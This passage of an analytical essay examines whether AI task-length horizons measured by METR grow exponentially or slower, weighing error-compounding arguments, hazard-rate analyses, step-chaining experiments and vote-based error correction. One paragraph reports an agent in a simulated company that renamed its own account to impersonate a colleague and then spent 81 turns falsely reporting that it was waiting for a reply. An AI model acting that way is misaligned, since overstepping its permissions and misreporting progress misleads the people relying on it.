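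A rough check suggests that $k = 2$ would have predicted poorly. In the original paper, GPT-2 has a horizon of two seconds in 2019 and o3 has a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. For the GPT-4 of March 2023, a step model with $k = 2$ that passes through both points gives 49 minutes, and an exponential through them gives seven. METR measured 5.4 minutes on its original suite. No value of $k$ would give a closer estimate than the exponential, because the exponential's is already too high and every step-model curve through the same end points lies above it in between. Harth could answer that his count shouldn't start in 2019, since he thinks GPT-4 did no sequential reasoning until mid-2023.

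*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an analysis on LessWrong, relies mainly on the newer suite, which leaves out the systems from before 2023. It fits four curves to the systems' estimated ability: steady growth, accelerating growth, a flexible curve that can bend either way, and an S-curve. Ability is measured on a scale where steady growth means the time horizon grows exponentially. All four curves fit about equally well, even when an appendix adds the older systems, although the longer record has a kink that is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The forecasts from the newer suite differ widely. On average, steady growth reaches a one-month time horizon in September 2028 and accelerating growth reaches it in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it.

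The flexible curve is the most relevant to Harth because it could have bent downwards, as the step model requires. It bent upwards instead, and according to the analysis, the data do not support slower-than-exponential growth, at least with this curve. This is only weak evidence against the step model, because an S-curve that soon levels off fits just as well. The analysis also treats METR's human times as exact, and notes that this makes its ranges too narrow.

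### What would count against each view

A single horizon is weak evidence against any of the three views, because supporters of each can adjust its constants. A run of doublings is harder to fit this way. If $k$ is 2, the doubling time should be four times as long as it is now after four more doublings. Four more doublings at an unchanged pace would rule out small values of $k$. Someone could still defend the step model with a $k$ of 7, but then a task with twice as many steps would take people 128 times as long, and nothing in the software figures suggests a value that high.

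If successive doublings of task length kept taking longer, or kept taking less time, over several generations of systems, that would be evidence against a fixed doubling time. If they took longer while compute kept growing at its old rate, that would favour the step model over a shortage of inputs as the explanation.

The superexponential view is harder to test early. Lifland expects doublings of task length to become substantially easier only when tasks take weeks to months. A constant doubling time from one week to several months would therefore be evidence against his view, but a constant doubling time at horizons of hours is not.

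In the worked example, November 2026 is too early to choose between the exponential model and the step model with $k = 2$. The forecasts are 64 and 30 hours, which differ by a factor of 2.1, so their ranges overlap if each can be off by a factor of two in either direction. In June 2027 the forecasts are 256 and 49 hours, and the ranges no longer overlap.

The measurements also have to be reliable at those lengths. Both forecasts for November 2026 are at or beyond the 30-hour limit of METR's January 2026 suite. METR had measured human times for only five of that suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the rest relied on estimates. If those estimates were systematically too high or too low for the longest tasks, the curve would bend for reasons unrelated to AI.

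## Whether errors make long chains of steps exponentially harder

Harth's suspicion that difficulty grows exponentially with the length of an argument resembles an older claim by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce text one token at a time, choosing each token based on the ones before it. LeCun argues that every token has a small chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, so long answers almost always fail. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the best-known version to a paper LeCun published in 2022. LeCun was still making the argument in 2025, and his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed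 at NYU seminar*.

At an error rate of 1% per token, half of all answers would contain an error by the end of a short paragraph. But language models often write correct answers thousands of tokens long, so either their error rate per token is far below 1%, or many of their errors do no lasting harm.

Miranda lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and nothing repairs them. Dropping the third changes the result most. Suppose that a system on the right track goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, and that a system on the wrong track gets back with probability $r$. The chance that it is on the right track after $n$ steps is then

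$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't depend on $n$. With $e$ at 1% and $r$ at 5%, the system has an 83% chance of being on the right track after both 100 and 500 steps. Without repairs, the chances would be 37% and less than 1%. The LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* contains a similar argument, that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong answer, detect the error, and replace the answer. Miranda proposes testing which formula better describes models that work with an automatic checker, but has no results yet.

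LeCun's formula describes one system at one time, so it is compatible with exponential progress if $e$ keeps halving. It gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while Harth's argument is about how hard it is to get a long chain right. That difficulty depends on whether the risk of error changes along the chain and on what the system can do about a mistake.

### How the risk changes along a task

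METR's data allow a rough test of the first question. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that each AI system has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. A system's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, so doubling the length of a task from that point cuts the chance of success to 25%. Ord calculates that the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

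Ord drew his curves over METR's and judged that both sets fit about equally well, although his had one free parameter and METR's had two. He didn't do a formal statistical comparison. He took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that AI agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

The people in METR's study did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, that would mean about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people repair more of their mistakes. But the results also combined people of different ability, and the better ones would make up most of the successes on long tasks.

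In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard rate after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. It used a Weibull curve, which is the earlier formula for risk that accumulates as a power of a chain's length, applied to human time instead of steps. If $h$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

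The estimated $\kappa$ was below 1 for every AI system, which means a falling hazard rate. It was around 0.6 for most of them and 0.37 for people. The table shows how much $\kappa$ matters for a worker with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Task length | Constant hazard ($\kappa = 1$) | Typical AI system ($\kappa = 0.6$) | People ($\kappa = 0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
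| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Ord also reports that $\kappa$ has hardly changed as AI systems have improved. Nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard rate at every point in the task. With $\kappa$ fixed, a falling hazard rate is compatible with a fixed doubling time.

Converting steps to minutes could produce the same numbers. Suppose the error rate per step is constant, but the time people need grows as the square of the number of steps, as in the worked comparison of growth curves. A task that takes people four times as long then has only twice as many steps, so the risk per human minute falls, and $\kappa$ is 0.5. If doubling the steps triples the time, $\kappa$ is about 0.63. So if Harth is right about human time, a constant error rate per step would give roughly the measured 0.6. This wouldn't explain why the figure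 for people is even lower.

### What repeated attempts can reveal

A third explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that METR's curves cannot rule it out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the tasks of every length carry a constant risk of about 1% per minute and the other half a constant risk of about 10%. An AI system then completes 48% of 20-minute tasks and 34% of 40-minute tasks. If all tasks carried the same constant risk, a 48% success rate at 20 minutes would fall to 23% at 40 minutes. The hazard rate appears to fall because the system fails nearly all the longer hard tasks, so its successes at those lengths come almost entirely from the easier ones.

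Running each task twice can separate the two explanations. In the example, the system succeeds both times on 34% of the 20-minute tasks, the same as its success rate for a single attempt at a 40-minute task. These rates match when the hazard rate is constant, because two attempts at a task then expose the system to the same total risk as one attempt at a task twice as long. If the hazard rate rises within a task, a single task less than twice as long carries that much risk, and if it falls, the task must be more than twice as long.

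*Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies this test to METR's records of individual runs. The required length was not clearly more than double for any AI system, so the data give no sign that hazard rates fall within tasks. It was clearly less than double for the five strongest systems in METR's original data, which suggests that hazard rates rise. This result held even when the paper compared only runs from different batches, to avoid glitches that affect runs launched together.

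The evidence for a rising hazard rate is weaker in METR's larger data set of January 2026. Only five of the ten strongest systems had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five showed a rising rate. When the analysis used all pairs of runs but only the tasks for which METR had measured human times, none of the ten systems showed one. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is like a short one that continues. If long tasks are a different and harder kind of work for AI, the hazard rate could appear to rise even if the risk of failure does not increase during a task. Telling these possibilities apart requires an experiment that makes the same task longer.

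### Adding numbers one at a time

Sinha and colleagues designed such an experiment, in which a language model is given a list that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" stands for 40 and "stone" for −15, the total after both is 25. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, so any failure comes from an error in carrying out the steps.

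The first experiment tested seven models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first word. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although their accuracy on the first word was about the same.

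The models became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a record containing a chosen share of mistakes, then tested them on turn 100. Smaller models did worse than on the first turn even when the whole record was correct, so the length of the text alone made the task harder for them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect with a correct record. But models of every size did worse as the share of mistakes rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, so a text full of mistakes may lead them to make more.

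Self-conditioning does not increase the hazard rate, strictly defined as the chance of failing given success so far. A model can react to a mistake only after making it, and by then it has already failed any task that allows no mistakes. In the experiment, the hazard rate rose because the text got longer, a problem the largest models had mostly overcome. Self-conditioning matters in tasks where mistakes can be repaired, because it makes further mistakes more likely when the model needs to recover.

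Reasoning models showed no self-conditioning. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Judging by their written reasoning, they work out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less likely to simply continue the text.

### Silent steps and written ones

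Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model can add in a single turn with at least 80% success. This is the closest measure to a direct count of Harth's steps.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% |
|---|---|
| Largest models without written reasoning | No more than 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

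If GPT-5's errors are independent, its result implies a per-step error rate of about one in 10,000.

The limit of six applies to models as different in size as Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2, which has about 30 times as many parameters. One reason for a low limit is that a model of this type passes its input through a fixed number of layers before it produces a token, and each layer can do only a limited amount of computation. Written reasoning gets around the limit because the model can read an intermediate result back in and start the next step from there. A LessWrong post summarized in Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* extends METR's time horizons to answers without written reasoning, which measures this ability by how long tasks take people instead of by the number of steps.

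Harth's guess of four steps is close to the silent limit, but he was describing reasoning models, which manage hundreds on this task. DeepSeek-V3 fails at four silent steps, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, manages more than 100. That looks much like the single trick that Harth thought might take AI from 4 steps to 1,000. He could fairly answer that adding small numbers is about as easy as a step can be. The steps also don't have to happen in sequence, since a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. The experiment shows that length alone doesn't make a chain hard, but a chain of 2,176 additions is weak evidence of how many difficult inferences GPT-5 could chain.

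### Success that drops within sixteen steps

Another experiment had much more discouraging results. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on chains of two to 32 steps and analysed 10,664 attempts. In three of the four kinds of task, the model follows a series of instructions to update account balances, track a variable whose value keeps changing, or edit a short piece of text. In the fourth, the model has to follow a trail by using a tool, and each use reveals only the next place to look.

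Mittal concludes that the success rate follows a geometric law, $r^H$, where $r$ is the reliability of each step and $H$ is the number of steps. This is LeCun's formula, and it fit the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

The paper's headline projections don't follow that law. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 42% for eight steps and 24% for a hundred. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02, and at a hundred steps the chance would be practically zero. No single reliability fits both projections, because 42% at eight steps requires 0.90 and 24% at a hundred requires 0.986. Mittal doesn't explain how the projections were calculated, but they may be averages of $r^H$ computed separately for each combination. If about a quarter of the combinations had a reliability very close to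 1, they would still succeed at a hundred steps after the rest had failed, and the average would be near 24%. As in the example of easy and hard tasks, the projections would then describe a mixture of models and tasks, and no single agent would follow them.

On the trail task, success fell faster than the geometric law predicts. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at four steps, 87% of the time at eight and 13% of the time at 16. With a constant error rate, 87% at eight steps would mean 76% at 16. Llama-3.3-70B went from 67% at eight steps to zero at 16, where a constant error rate would give about 45%. These results are better evidence of a rising hazard rate than the evidence Mittal gives, a drop in accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of a long attempt to 44% in the last third. Those averages appear to include attempts that had already gone wrong. If a wrong balance makes every later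 balance wrong, accuracy falls along the chain even when the risk of a first mistake stays the same.

The evidence is limited. The success rates on the trail task are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each rate comes from only about 15 attempts. One small model did better at 16 steps than at four. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by 2026 standards. If error rates keep halving, a steep fall in success on longer chains supports the step model only if each added step doubles the total risk. Tests of one generation of models on chains of two, four, eight and 16 steps can't establish that.

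### Mistakes that nobody repairs

Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also tested whether a shorter text helps, by giving models a summary of the current state and only the most recent part of the history. This made success fall faster as the number of steps grew. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning. The two results are compatible if performance depends on what the remaining text contains. In the running-total experiment, the removed text contained earlier mistakes, while in Mittal's tasks it may have contained work the model still needed.

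In more realistic work, agents often have the information they need to notice a mistake but don't use it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, information contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error.

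Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. It then spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although it could have checked the recipient on any of them.

The study can't show how often agents recover, because it includes only failed runs. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude, also did the annotation. Its annotations can be compared with human labels of the decisive mistake for the Who&When runs, which make up most of the sample, though those labels answer a slightly different question. Still, the results suggest that many agents have the evidence they need to correct themselves but fail to because they don't check. If so, a system that forces a check after every step should do much better.

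### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves. In earlier experiments, the best reasoning models reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more. The new system solved it with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

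The system uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, and asks it for one move at a time. Each request contains only the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, so that earlier mistakes and irrelevant text can't affect the answer. The system sends the same request several times and accepts an answer once it has three more votes than any other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs that the answer is wrong.

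Suppose that the model gives the right answer with probability $p$ and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, which is the worst case for voting. If an answer needs a lead of $v$ votes, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{v}}$$

If $p$ is 99.9%, using a single answer per move gives practically no chance of a million correct moves in a row. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each additional vote in the lead divides the error rate per move by about a thousand, so the lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

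Meyerson and colleagues also work out the cost when the model makes $m$ moves before each vote instead of one. If $c$ is the cost of one move and $n$ the total number of moves, then

$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{c\,n\,v}{p^{\,m-1}\,(2p-1)}, \qquad v \text{ grows as } \ln n$$

With a vote after every move, $m$ is 1 and the cost grows as $n \ln n$. A puzzle with a million moves then costs about 2,000 times as much as one with a thousand. But the cost grows exponentially with $m$, because all the moves since the last vote have to be right. At $p = 99.9\%$, voting after every thousand moves makes the task about 2.7 times as expensive as voting after every move, and voting after every 10,000 makes it about 22,000 times as expensive.

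The result depends on features of the puzzle that most work lacks. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, the division into steps was obvious, and a short description of the disks contained everything needed for the next move. Voting also works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, extra votes make it more likely to win. In a trial with 10,000 moves, two independent runs never got the same move wrong, but in the full puzzle a few moves had unusually high error rates, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting lengthened their chains only slightly, so even on simple tasks the method doesn't always help much.

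### When length becomes exponentially expensive

The exponent in the puzzle's formula contains the number of steps between checks, not the length of the whole task. The same is true of other ways of catching mistakes. If a system repeats any stretch of $m$ steps that fails a reliable check, each stretch takes $1/p^m$ attempts on average, so the whole task takes about $n/p^m$ steps. The table compares five arrangements, assuming the model doesn't improve and the budget grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier example of Harth's claim.

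| How the system catches mistakes | Cost of $n$ steps grows as | Effect of a fivefold budget |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only the finished result and starts again | $n/p^n$ | Adds a nearly fixed number of steps |
| Rereads all earlier steps after each new one | $n^2$ | About 2.2 times as many steps |
| Votes on every step | $n \ln n$ | Slightly less than 5 times as many |
| Checks reliably every $m$ steps | $n/p^m$ | 5 times as many |
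| Checks reliably after every step | $n/p$ | 5 times as many |

Only the first arrangement produces the step model. In all the others, the chain grows exponentially or almost exponentially if the budget grows exponentially, even if the AI model never improves.

Even without intermediate checks, a model needs few attempts to complete a chain correctly until the chain becomes long compared with $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the per-step error rate. A model that goes wrong once in 10,000 steps needs on average about 1.2 attempts at a chain of 2,000 steps. At one error in 1,000 steps it needs about seven, and at one in 100 it needs more than 500 million. A more reliable model can therefore handle longer chains before the exponential growth in attempts begins to matter.

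These calculations treat mistakes as random slips that another attempt has a fair chance of avoiding. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same METR task usually all succeed or all fail. If a model lacks an ability the task requires, neither voting nor starting again will help, and the length of the chain isn't the obstacle. Similarly, in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agents to their state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 cases. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again.

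Some kinds of work can be checked along the way. A programmer can often run a test after each change, and a proof checker can verify each line of a formal proof. But someone choosing a research direction may learn only after months that an early judgement was wrong, and even then may not know which one. This is close to Harth's type B, reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify. His expectation of one more step per period is most plausible for this and other open-ended work, if the error rate per step on such judgements stays high enough that most long attempts fail.

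## What the measured time horizons show

METR's record of time horizons shows how quickly AI systems improve from one generation to the next, whereas experiments on chains of steps show only how one generation fails. If Harth is right, each doubling should take longer than the last. But the horizon has doubled faster since he wrote his post in February 2025 than it did in earlier years.

### The estimates up to January 2026

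METR's reported doubling time depends on the set of tasks and the year the trend line starts. The first row of the table gives the estimate by Kwa and colleagues, and the other rows come from METR's January 2026 revision. METR gave no intervals for the two shortest estimates.

| Published | Tasks | Systems released since | Doubling time in days (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | 2019 | 207 |
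| January 2026 | 170 | 2019 | 196 (162–223) |
| January 2026 | 170 | 2023 | 165 (129–211) |
| January 2026 | 228 | 2023 | 131 (107–161) |
| January 2026 | 170 | 2024 | 109 |
| January 2026 | 228 | 2024 | 89 |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The first GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 (with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9), while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. METR didn't retest any system from before 2023, but when it combined the old results for those systems with the new ones, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days.

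METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests. On the original 170 tasks, this change alone moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and o3's from 94 to 78. These differences are well within the confidence intervals, and METR attributes only a small part of the revision to the software change.

The starting year matters because progress was uneven. On the new suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version has a horizon of 3.6 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 is steeper because it leaves out this flat stretch. In August 2025, Redwood Research put the doubling time at about 185 days during 2024 and 135 days during 2025. Both are longer than METR's 109 days since 2024 on the original tasks. Slopes over one or two years depend heavily on which systems come first and last. Still, all these estimates for recent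 years are shorter than the original seven months.

### Claude Opus 4.6 at the edge of the suite

Redwood Research had seen reasonable arguments that very fast progress might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, fell well short. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026. METR corrected its fit the following month, which put the model's horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

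The suite had few tasks hard enough to test a system this strong, so the fitted curve was poorly constrained at the long end. This is why the faulty penalty in METR's regression had mattered. It made every curve too shallow, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so strong systems got horizons that were too long.

Mistakes on easy tasks have the same effect. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

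A handful of tasks can change the measured horizon as much as the choice of curve does. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because the system had done very well on a few long machine-learning tasks among them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

The human times are noisy too. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. To estimate how noise affects the horizon, METR added more random noise to the times, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It stresses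 that this method is very uncertain.

The table shows how these adjustments affect the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released just under a year apart. It uses a 60-minute time horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout because METR's adjustments generally change the estimates for earlier systems much less.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
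|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | 3.2 months |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 h | 3.6 months |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 3.9 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 4.0 months |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 4.7 months |

These adjustments all lower the horizon, so some of the apparent speed-up probably comes from testing strong systems on too few long tasks.

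In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It also noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound can show that the horizon is still growing, but not whether the doubling time has changed. METR also warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable systems. When it last updated the page, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

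### A working week in November 2026

METR needed longer tasks to continue the series, and Kinniment and colleagues published results from such tasks on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take people about a working week. The doubling time is about 3.6 months.

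The new doubling time of 3.6 months confirms that doublings have become faster than in METR's original paper, which gave seven months, but not that they were still speeding up in 2026. It is about 110 days, between METR's January 2026 estimates of 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America describes METR's original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but that is close to the 131-day estimate, not the original paper's figure.

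Doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that this pace would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but a trend line fitted over several years would be slow to show one.

The working-week horizon is a round figure from a press report, and it comes from a different set of tasks than the earlier horizons. It is therefore useful for testing the step model only if the predictions differ from it by much more than a factor of two.

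### Have doublings been taking longer?

They do differ by that much for the values of $k$ that seem plausible. In the step model with $k = 2$, where twice the steps take people four times as long, the horizon grows as the square of the number of steps. If steps arrive at a steady rate, the square root of the horizon therefore rises in a straight line:

$$\sqrt{h(t)} = \sqrt{h_0} + s\,t$$

Here $s$ is a constant. Two measurements are enough to determine the line, and we don't have to guess how many steps a system can chain together.

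The first GPT-4 (March 2023) had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had one of 60 minutes. The square roots of these horizons are 1.9 and 7.7, so the root rose by about 0.25 a month. The next table extends this linear trend in the square root to later systems, along with an exponential through the same two points, which doubles every 5.7 months. The table counts a working week as 40 hours.

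| System | Release | Measured horizon | Step model, $k = 2$ | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 1.7 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.0 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 2.5 hours | About 9 hours |

Both models' predictions are too low, but the step model's are much further off. After Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the step model predicts that the next doubling will take almost 13 months. The measured doubling time over the following year averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 months, depending on the estimate used for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lowest of those estimates, 5 hours and 20 minutes, is nearly three times the step model's prediction.

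The same formula also fails from a later start, which Harth could defend on the grounds that reasoning models began to gain steps faster in 2025. If the formula is fitted to o3's 121 minutes in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November, the horizon would take another 33 months to reach 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra arrived after nine months. Even if its true horizon were only 20 hours, the formula would put that horizon 18 months after Opus 4.5. The results are nearly the same on METR's original task suite.

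Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty stays roughly flat across tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. The horizon crossed most of that range between the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each doubling in that period should have been unusually easy. Later doublings still came faster, which makes the comparison even less favorable to the step model.

The record doesn't rule out a slight lengthening of the doubling time. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, and Claude Opus 4.6's was 5 hours and 20 minutes, the average doubling time rose from 4.8 months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.1 months after it. A step model with $k$ at about 5 would fit that rise, but people would then need about 32 times as long for twice as many steps, which is far above anything in the software figures.

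The latest results also don't show whether the doubling time is still changing. The horizon doubled about every 4.0 months from Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6 Astra, compared with every 3.2 months over the previous year. But if METR's adjustment for noise is right, the doubling time fell from 3.9 months to 2.9, so progress sped up rather than slowed down. The illustrative curves put the September 2026 horizon at 25 hours for the step model with $k = 2$ and 40 hours for the exponential, but those curves already assumed a horizon of 16 hours in April.

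### Why the data still allow several curves

Gentle bends are hard to detect because they stay close to a straight line for years. Imagine a horizon whose rate of growth rises steadily from two doublings a year to four over three years, so that its doubling time halves from six months to three. It grows by nine doublings in all, the same as an exponential with three doublings a year. The largest gap between the curves comes halfway through:

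$$\text{exponential: } 3 \times 1.5 = 4.5 \text{ doublings}, \qquad \text{accelerating: } 2 \times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.5^2 = 3.75 \text{ doublings}$$

A gap of three quarters of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, which is less than the uncertainty in many individual horizon estimates. But if both trends continued for another three years, the accelerating curve would add 15 doublings and the exponential nine, and their forecasts would differ by a factor of 64.

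This explains how the four curves that Jonas Moss fitted in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* could match the record about equally well but give very different forecasts. His result is compatible with the failure of the step model at $k = 2$, because that model bends far more sharply than his curves. When the model is drawn through the first GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts a horizon of nearly six hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR measured one hour.

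Epoch AI had a similar lack of data on WeirdML V2, the only one of its four measures that showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Some sharper curves do fail. The simplest hyperbola grows towards infinity at a fixed date $t_c$:

$$h(t) = \frac{A}{t_c - t}$$

If the horizon grows hyperbolically and becomes infinite at time $t_c$, the time left until $t_c$ halves whenever the horizon doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A hyperbola drawn through the horizons of the first GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have become infinite in April 2025. METR reports that the hyperbola it tested in its original paper also fitted much worse than the exponential.

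This doesn't refute the superexponential model behind *AI 2027*, in which each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last. A hyperbola behaves that way if $t_c - t$ is raised to the power of about 6.6, which makes the curve much closer to an exponential. If each doubling from the first GPT-4 onwards had taken 10% less time than the last, the average doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 would have been about 3.8 months, in the middle of the measured range. A single switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would fit about as well.

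### The S-curve that levelled off too soon

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argued that METR's data already supported a slowdown. It fitted an S-curve to the horizons and found that the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, had already passed. It also proposed a model with separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, in which growth would reach an inflection point soon. It aimed more to show how fragile exponential forecasts are than to make its own forecast.

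The single S-curve has predicted later horizons poorly. A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in METR's January table, at 5.3 hours, so if growth had already passed the inflection point, the ceiling could be no higher than about 11 hours, or 24 hours using the top of Claude Opus 4.5's interval. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours, which is weak evidence against that ceiling given the uncertainty, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 40.

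The model with two S-curves is harder to refute because the inflection point for reasoning could still come later, even though the November results showed no slowdown. The overall trend can also look exponential for as long as new techniques keep starting new S-curves.

A ceiling is hard to find early, for a reason that the formula for an S-curve makes clear. If $r$ is the growth rate at the start and $L$ the ceiling, the rate when the horizon is $h$ is

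$$r\left(1 - \frac{h}{L}\right)$$

At a horizon of five hours, growth has slowed by 50% if the ceiling is ten hours, by 20% if it is 25 hours, and by only 1% if it is 500 hours. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is too wide to distinguish a 20% slowdown from a 1% slowdown. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve, which is that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

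### Errors in the human times

All these comparisons depend on how long the tasks take people. METR treats the average time of the successful attempts as exact, even when only one or two people succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, and the intervals around individual horizons widened by 14%.

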